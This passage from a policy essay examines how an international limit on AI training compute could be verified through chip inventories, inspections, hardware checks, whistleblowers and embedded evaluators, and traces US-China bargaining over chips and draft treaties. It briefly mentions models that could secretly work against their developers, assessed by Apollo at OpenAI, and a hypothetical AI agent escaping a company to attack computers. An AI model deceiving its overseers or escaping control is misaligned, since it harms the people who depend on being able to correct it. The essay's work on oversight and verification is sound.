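Owners should have to declare their chips once they control a few hundred in total, wherever the chips are. If they had to declare only buildings with more than 3,000 chips, a developer could reach the training limit without declaring anything, by using 800 chips in a single building for a year or eight linked sites of 400 chips each for 90 days. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to split runs between sites with little loss of efficiency. Cloud companies would also have to declare their large customers, since a developer could rent chips from several companies.

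Such a low threshold would burden many organisations that will never train a frontier model. A higher limit is much easier to check. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 29 million chip-days, or about 320,000 chips for 90 days, so declarations could begin at tens of thousands of chips. By contrast, 3,200 chips are about one in 500 of the H100s Nvidia was expected to ship in 2024.

### Four questions for inspectors

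*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a plan that much of the later work builds on. Under this plan, chips would occasionally store a trace of what they were training, and developers would keep records to explain the traces. Inspectors would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking compliance into four questions. Did each declared run happen as the developer described it? Did the run obey the rules? Were the declared chips used for any other large job? Does anyone have a hidden stock of chips?

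A cheat will use the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false records but only 20 per cent of hidden stocks, a cheat who hides a stock has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, and better checks on records would not raise that chance.

### Chip inventories and supply records

An inventory of advanced chips would show how many each owner has, where they are, and how fast that number is growing, but nothing about the owner's models. Because only a few companies make these chips, inspectors could record their serial numbers at the factory and track each one until its owner destroys it.

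Governments could start a registry of new chips using the sales records manufacturers already have. Older chips are harder to trace. In 2023 Shavit warned that governments might be unable to find many of the hundreds of thousands already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips that year. Older chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but this takes years.

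*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks for export controls that could later be used for an AI agreement. One check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Export officials do not use this method yet, but it can be done with existing technology. It reveals a chip's rough location but not what the chip is doing.

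### Data-centre declarations and inspections

Owners would declare their sites and how they use them, and inspectors would visit to confirm the declarations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for verifying AI agreements. Seven rely on inspectors at the site, while only four rely on monitoring devices built into or attached to chips.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. In Shavit's plan they choose chips at random, confirm the serial numbers, read the stored traces and look for tampering. Suppose 3,200 of an owner's 100,000 chips, or 3.2 per cent, hold evidence of a forbidden run. If inspectors examine s chips, their chance of finding at least one of these is

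1 − (1 − 0.032)ˢ

which reaches 90 per cent when s is 71. In the earlier four-developer example, deterring the free rider would take 13 chips and deterring the sceptic 56.

Inspectors cannot prove a violation from a trace stored before the run passed the limit. Shavit's method therefore guarantees a good chance of detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, though inspectors can compensate by looking for runs half the size of the limit.

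Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to have a 90 per cent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in the world within 30 days. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make 232,000 chip checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. But the number of checks grows with the world's stock of chips, which is probably now larger than he assumed.

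A visit exposes a building's layout and equipment. Hosts of nuclear inspections limit this exposure by escorting the inspectors. Shavit suggests that owners could also remove the storage from a server and send the rest to a neutral site. Visits to count chips could begin as soon as governments agreed to them, but checks of stored traces would have to wait until chips could record them reliably.

### Power and satellite evidence

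Satellites can photograph data centres under construction and detect the heat they give off. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the 3,200 chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would draw about 4.5 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory might use. The 320,000 chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would draw about 450 megawatts, close to half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites can therefore help find very large runs but may easily miss one near 10²⁵ FLOP.

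Governments already collect satellite images, and they don't need the other side's consent to do so. The images show where data centres are and roughly how big they are, but not what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement to other checks, because a determined state could disguise a data centre.

With power meters inside a declared data centre, inspectors could compare the electricity used with what the declared work should have needed, and ask about any excess. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of just over 3 per cent could hide the 3,200 chips needed for a forbidden run. A meter could also contain hidden spying equipment, so both sides would have to examine it. Baker and colleagues say that engineers still have to develop or identify suitable sensors and find better ways to interpret the readings.

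### Re-running part of a training run

During training, a developer can save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data and settings. An inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that the result roughly matches the next saved copy. If a developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and falsified 100 of them, testing 20 gives an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one of the false ones. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, repeating 20 intervals takes 5,800 chip-days, or 2 per cent of the original computation.

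Re-running a training run reproduces its results only approximately, because chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers. This leaves some room for forgery, and researchers still need better tests to detect it. Re-running also checks only the runs a developer has declared.

The records contain nearly every secret a developer has, so Harack and colleagues propose testing them in a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The developer would first hand over a short digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Later the developer would load the records into the data centre, where an automated test would check them and release only the result.

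This would protect the inspectors' secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

Researchers have not yet worked out how to build such a centre securely enough for state secrets. But *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a smaller trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The three inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. Harack thinks companies could use this approach widely now.

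### Secure hardware

The trial relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips. This feature lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, so that others can trust the result without seeing the data. Harack considers it good enough for checking commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep out American or Chinese state hackers.

Baker and colleagues are more sceptical and think people could hack current versions. A software update can't fix some flaws because they are in the chip itself. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues also warn that if designers had to add new features, it would take several years for enough chips to have them.

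Separate devices could avoid some of these problems, for instance by recording the data that passes between chips. Making them doesn't require the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could build them together or inspect them closely. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues see more obstacles, because the devices that reveal the most would require changes to the equipment around the chips, and full coverage might take millions of devices.

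*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, without using a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would be raw evidence that the chips had been working, but inspectors would still have to determine whether the work followed the rules.

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious effort would probably make this possible. Baker and colleagues don't estimate how long it will take, and say people will probably be able to defeat the technical checks until research has advanced substantially.

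Some proposed hardware would not run work that breaks the rules. This would enforce a limit as well as check it, but a holdout might fear that a rival could use the hardware to switch off the holdout's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest having a few of the owner's own chips issue the approvals while inspectors watch, so that the inspectors would know about each approval but could not block it.

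### Whistleblowers

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew about a forbidden run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With only 20 people, it would be 18 per cent.

An agreement could make whistleblowers more likely to expose violations by letting employees see what their employer has declared, having them meet inspectors regularly, and offering rewards. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing ready to use because it needs no new technology and regulators already use it elsewhere. It also need not reveal much confidential information if inspectors ask only agreed questions about violations.

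Baker and colleagues also propose interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. They count interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowing as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four questions. The other three layers are features built into chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful and don't think an agreement should depend on people alone. Their caution seems right, because a government can threaten informers or confine a project to a small, loyal team. Such a team will also find it easier to manage a large run as AI takes over more of the research.

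### Embedded evaluators in 2026

Embedded evaluators can follow a company's plans and decisions, so they could notice a forbidden training run before it starts. They could also see more of the company's secrets than most inspectors do. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies could admit them without waiting for new hardware, and two did so in 2026.

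On 18 September Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture to carry out embedded evaluation, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including being able to watch models in training and speak directly to staff. It acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

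Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. Anthropic says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for such evaluations. This is not a fee to Accenture, although The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years.

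Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) notes that the two companies formed a partnership in 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. An evaluator that helps sell a company's product may hesitate to report that the company is dangerous.

METR is more independent financially. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free access to their models. The American Conservative objects that the foundation Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. A rival of Anthropic might reasonably want a second evaluator because of these connections, although they don't show that METR has softened any finding.

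OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training data, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
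| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | Less than METR had outlined in an October proposal |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and fix faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

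Critics said these terms fell well short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they may ask to speak to other employees.

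Apollo's terms for working at OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a company can protect secrets without suppressing every criticism. A team of six will work there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

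These terms are better than those of a pilot at OpenAI that summer, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. According to CNA, the two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Control over access may matter more than pay, because even an unpaid evaluator can miss a forbidden run if the company chooses which documents and employees it sees. None of OpenAI's four evaluators is assigned to check a limit on training. To do that, they would need to see how the company uses all its chips and which runs it has planned. They would also need the right to warn the other members of an agreement quickly, since 3,200 chips can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, before Apollo's four months are over.

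An evaluator could warn a company's rivals without revealing any secrets, by telling them only whether the company was within the limit and giving the details to a regulator.

### Letting a holdout disclose in stages

A wary holdout may accept limited checks before it accepts full inspection. Shavit suggests exempting some chips from monitoring at first, then giving owners reasons to include more. Harack and colleagues suggest introducing an agreement gradually and letting some checks happen well after the work they cover.

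In the first stage, the holdout could declare its chips and sites, let employees report violations and hand over fingerprints of its training records. If its rivals did the same and nobody leaked anything, inspectors could start sampling chips and installing meters. Once the neutral data centre was ready, the holdout could load its old records there for testing. The fingerprints would prevent it from rewriting the records in the meantime, so its early promises could still be checked. The delay would also protect its training methods until they had lost some of their value.

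The main objection to partial checks is that they give false assurance. Suppose a country has a million chips and exempts 10 per cent from monitoring. The exempt 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so even perfect monitoring of the other 900,000 would be nearly useless. A careful developer that trusted the monitoring could be worse off than one that knew it had no protection. Delayed checks carry a similar risk, because they may not prove a violation until the violator has trained its model.

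Partial checks can still make cheating harder. A developer that has to avoid declared chips must buy and house others and involve more people, and each step may expose it. The same 100,000 exempt chips would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so inspectors and informers would have much longer to notice it.

The early stages should therefore have a high limit, which members could lower as the exemptions shrink. A high limit makes it easier for a holdout to join, but it also lets developers train any dangerous model that needs less computation than that limit.

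## What China and its developers would want in return for limits

Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI training. President Trump gives competition with China as a reason not to slow down, but in 2026 he rejected limits more openly than Beijing did. China's government and its AI developers want somewhat different things.

### What Beijing has asked for

Beijing responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September 2026, two days after he published it. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor rejected a limit on training in these remarks.

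Guo was probably objecting to other parts of the essay, where Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the world and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A senior Chinese security official also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

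Chinese officials take the danger seriously. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* describes an updated safety framework from China's cyberspace regulator. The framework warns of larger and more sophisticated cyberattacks and stresses the need to watch for progress that outruns people's ability to control it. Such monitoring could help a government decide when to impose a limit, but it is not itself a limit.

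President Xi Jinping wants China to help write the rules for AI. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", The Daily Jagran (2026) reports. He has offered to help developing countries build their AI abilities, and he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di urged Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI abroad. A limit that stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models would take away much of what Xi offers these countries.

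Beijing would probably ask for a role in drafting any agreement, freedom to publish open-weight models below the limit, and relief from chip controls. It is unlikely to sign a text that American companies or officials wrote without Chinese involvement. In the nuclear test-ban talks, it bargained for months over who could order an inspection.

### What the developers want

Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown, according to Mint. The documents they have signed and their companies' business models give some idea of what they might accept.

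Zhipu has made the strongest promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul. Each signatory promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Zhipu thus accepted a safety condition on training without requiring its rivals to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so the promise has the same weakness as US company policies.

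In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts a company's purchases of American technology, and accused it of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu would presumably want to come off that list in return for accepting a stricter limit.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about the risks, but they did not agree to stop training. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Chips could therefore be worth more to DeepSeek than any cash payment.

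Alibaba develops models and also sells cloud computing, so even under a cap it could earn money from extra chips by renting them to customers who run permitted models. But its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025 that the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence, which a permanent cap would rule out.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, competes by offering capable open models cheaply. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models, were Chinese in April 2026. It attributes the growing popularity of models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Zhipu and MiniMax to their low cost and to demand for open models that can run agents. A cap at the American frontier would suit these companies if it let them catch up. A ban on open-weight release would threaten their main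 advantage, though Xiaomi might give up less than the others because it also sells phones and cars.

Chinese developers also learn from American models. In September three US security agencies accused them of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If American developers stopped improving their models, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from.

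Some Chinese scientists want stricter limits than either government does. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese researchers agreed with Western colleagues on several red lines. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which addresses the same danger as Amodei's waiting period. In October 2025 Yao and Zhang also signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Beijing could draw on these respected scientists to defend a limit at home, though their support doesn't commit the government to anything.

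### Which government is the holdout?

Neither government has publicly offered the other a specific limit on training or had to refuse one. Trump has come closest to refusing in advance. In September he called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Before meeting Xi that month, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. At the White House, Xi replied in effect that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control.

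Xi sounds more willing, but "human control" sets no limit on how large a model a developer may train. Beijing also gives up very little by endorsing the phrase while Washington is refusing limits anyway.

The American and Chinese governments each point to the other. Trump says "whoever wins" the AI race will win altogether. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that Chinese models are used in AI-based attacks and that the best defence is to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Chinese officials say the United States is using its lead to hold China back.

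The American and Chinese complaints need different answers. If fear of losing a race is the real American reason for refusing, a verified Chinese promise to stop would address it. That promise might not persuade Trump, who has also called the danger a "hoax" and in that respect resembles the sceptic in the four-developer example. A joint halt would not address the Chinese complaint at all if the chip controls stayed in place.

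Trump sounded more flexible after he met Xi again in November. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that he said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Either government could find out what the other would accept by proposing a precise limit that would bind both. So far each has been able to blame the other without finding out.

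### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May summit mainly produced a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the first two summits together produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks.

Most of the detail came in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI before the summit. After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says both governments confirmed the channel. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid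 AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a more tentative agreement "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other.

Beijing called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Agreeing on how to test models would help the two governments write a limit later, because a limit would require them to judge each other's models by the same standard.

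In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi repeated his call for human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders gathered there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

On 20 November Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to always involve people in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This could cover more than a 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement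 from the talks. Nobody has said publicly what counts as involvement or as a major action.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it limit training? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings about serious incidents | No |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Talks on risks and benefits, and on how to test models | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | How armed forces use AI | No |
| Trump's "joint guardrails" | Not specified | Not so far |
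| US chip controls | Chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent | Indirectly, for Chinese companies only |

The incident channel could still make a later limit safer. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, Beijing could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. Similar talks could help two governments that had agreed on a limit settle a suspected breach before either abandoned it. But none of the promises on this list would restrict the size of the models either side trains.

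The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### American chip controls

Chips are the strongest inducement the United States could offer, and it has been changing the terms of access without asking for any restraint on training. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. This opened a way for China to buy the H200, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell.

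The rule published in the Federal Register caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. The seller must show that the exports would not reduce supply in the United States, and buyers must keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. These terms protect American customers and are meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, but they do not limit the size of the models a buyer can train with the chips.

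Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. They were not allowed to buy the most advanced ones, but the rules did not clearly stop them from using those chips in other countries' data centres. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for advanced chips then grew in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to close this route. Its new rule requires a licence to export chips to any data centre in the world that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, and that it can cover chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The rule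 also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

The rule's threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, so 750 chips would need almost 390 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take them more than a century. The rule therefore tightly caps what a Chinese company can train on rented American chips without a licence. It does not cover chips inside China in the same way, and a company that accepts a limit gains nothing under it.

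China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. China can retaliate by withholding gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals it had previously banned from export to the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of the ban was due to expire later in November.

Trump has suggested that China will eventually get better chips. In an interview from Shenzhen, he said that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips in China in "two years or three years", once it had something newer, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. On 30 November he said again that China should not have them, and that two coming Nvidia chips would make Blackwell obsolete, according to Vedomosti's *Трамп: Nvidia выпустит два чипа мощнее Blackwell*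 (2026). The remarks are compatible if he still means to allow the sales later.

His timetable depends on Nvidia's progress, not on anything China does, which makes the chips a weaker inducement. If Beijing expects Blackwells in 2029 anyway, an offer to sell them in 2027 in return for restraint would give it access only two years earlier, though two years is a long time in AI. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he may not be in office to keep the promise. Congress is also considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months.

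### Trading chips for restraint

In one possible deal, a Chinese developer would declare its chips, accept a limit on its largest runs and let inspectors check both. In return, the United States would license a certain number of better chips each year for as long as the checks found no breach. American developers would accept the same limit.

The main attraction is that the controls would become a penalty developers could escape by joining, as countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. The United States would not need a new legal system for this, since officials already decide licences under the November rule case by case, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes. A licensed chip would also have a known owner and location, unlike a smuggled one.

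There is a case for making the offer soon, because American chips will be a weaker concession once Chinese factories can replace them. Foreign inspectors would also find it harder to trace chips made and sold entirely inside China. Beijing is already steering its companies towards Chinese chips. PC Gamer's *Trump says that nobody 'other than the United States' should have Nvidia's*, from November 2025, reports that officials had told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from domestic makers. A year later Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

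But these purchasing rules also show a weakness in the offer, since DeepSeek may badly want American chips that Beijing would rather it did without. The government might value chipmaking equipment more, because that would help it become independent. Washington would be giving up much more, though, because China could use the equipment to make chips for many years, whether or not it kept to the limit.

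Opponents expect the chips to arm a rival. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that China's Communist Party wants dominance in critical technologies, not coexistence. In May 2026 Anthropic argued for stronger efforts to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories, so that the United States would have a commanding lead by 2028. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes several assumptions behind this, including that the next two years will decide the competition. If they don't, the main effect of withholding chips for a few years could be to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry.

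Even someone who rejects Anthropic's view of Beijing should worry that China could leave the deal and keep the chips. If it left after receiving 100,000 H100-class chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on them in about 290 days. With only the first 25,000, the same run would take more than three years. Delivering the chips in small instalments therefore protects the United States, though China could finish sooner by adding its own chips.

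Renting out chips would be safer for the United States than selling them. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia could record how much computing a Chinese customer used and cut the customer off on the day of a breach, leaving it with no chips to use elsewhere. Yet the November rule restricts such rentals, while the January rule allows the sale of H200s, which a buyer can keep. A government that wanted to use chips to bargain for restraint would have reason to license rentals before sales.

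Chinese developers would have to trust that Washington would not cut them off for some other reason. According to The National Law Review, the Commerce Department now says that renting these chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although many companies had believed it was allowed. A developer whose business depended on American permission would want a guarantee that officials could not reinterpret the terms like this.

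The other objection is that offering chips in return for limits rewards refusal. If Beijing gets Nvidia's Blackwell chips for accepting a limit, others may hold out for the same, and a government already under export controls may conclude that resisting them worked. Offering the same published terms to every developer that accepts inspection would reduce this problem, because nobody could gain by waiting for a better offer. Keeping the export controls on everyone else would also give developers a reason not to delay.

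A promise of no further export controls might be a smaller concession, since it would leave the existing restrictions in place and so would not add to China's computing power. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to stop the "spiral" of American export controls. Trump could not make this promise alone, because the MATCH Act, a bill now in Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China whatever he had agreed with Xi.

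### What a lag does to a freeze or a ceiling

The value of the chips also depends on what kind of limit China accepts and how far behind it is. Amodei estimated that it was 6 to 12 months behind at most. Asia Society found that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 scored within a few per cent of the leading American models at the time. That suggests a fairly small gap, though a difference in test scores can't be converted directly into months.

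Suppose capability is measured in months of progress at the frontier's present pace, and a Chinese developer 9 months behind gains one month of capability each month. If a freeze stops every developer at its current capability, the Chinese developer stays 9 months behind.

Under a common ceiling at today's frontier, the American leader stops immediately and the Chinese developer continues until it catches up after 9 months.

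A staged ceiling starts in the same place, then rises by three months' worth of progress every six months if safety work has kept up. The leader takes three months to reach each new ceiling, then waits three months for the next one. The Chinese developer, still moving at full speed, catches up with the leader after 12 months.

| | 6 months behind | 9 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
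| Freeze | Never draws level | Never draws level | Never draws level |
| Common ceiling at today's frontier | Level after 6 months | Level after 9 months | Level after 12 months |
| Staged ceiling | Level after 6 months | Level after 12 months | Level after 18 months |

A freeze looks like the terms India refused in 1996, but it would still be better for China than no agreement if China expected to fall further behind. If chip controls were about to widen the gap from 9 months to 15, for example, a freeze would hold it at 9. Tighter controls could therefore make a freeze more acceptable to Beijing, but if Beijing expects to overcome them, it has a strong reason to wait.

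Either ceiling suits China better and requires more of the United States, which would give up its lead. A staged ceiling is easier for Washington to accept because it lets American developers keep improving and usually delays China in catching up. The two sides could also bargain over the size and timing of each step without reopening the whole agreement.

These calculations assume that the Chinese developer keeps its speed after the leader slows down. It might slow down too, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from. At half speed, a developer 9 months behind would need 18 months to reach a common ceiling. Under the staged ceiling, it would never catch up, and the gap would settle at between 6 and 7.5 months.

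Chips matter again if the ceiling is a number of FLOP. A developer with 320,000 H100-class chips can complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, while one with 50,000 needs about 580 days. The same limit would apply to both, but the second developer could make little use of the compute it allowed. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask for chips together with a compute ceiling, and Washington could adjust the supply to control how quickly China caught up.

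The choice between a common ceiling and a freeze matters less if the gap is small. If China is only two months behind, the United States would give up just a two-month lead by accepting a common ceiling, and a freeze would keep China only that far behind. Trump tells Americans that they are leading "by a lot", which makes an equal ceiling look like a much larger sacrifice. The dialogue's plan to compare testing methods might help if it led to a shared estimate of the gap, but each government would have to show the other its best models and could be tempted to hold some back.

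## Draft treaties and their rules for countries that stay outside

The United States and China have not proposed a limit on training to each other, but researchers outside government have drafted several for them. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, draws on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Later designs differ widely on what members should do if a state that could build a dangerous model refuses to sign.

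### An agreement led by the United States and China

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted an agreement of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team wants to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

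| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No reporting or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

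Meta's Llama 3.1 took about forty times as much compute as the draft treaty's upper limit allows. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also bans research into better training methods and better AI chips.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which each have a veto and can together amend the agreement without a vote of its other members. A French company that wanted to train a model at 10²³ FLOP would need both an American and a Chinese inspector to agree, even though France might have no seat on the Council. This arrangement suits the United States and China, whose consent matters most, but gives other countries a reason to hesitate about joining.

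The draft sets no condition for taking effect. In practice it needs both countries, because they supply the Council and the inspectors. Negotiators could require only those two ratifications, rather than give dozens of states a veto as the nuclear test ban did.

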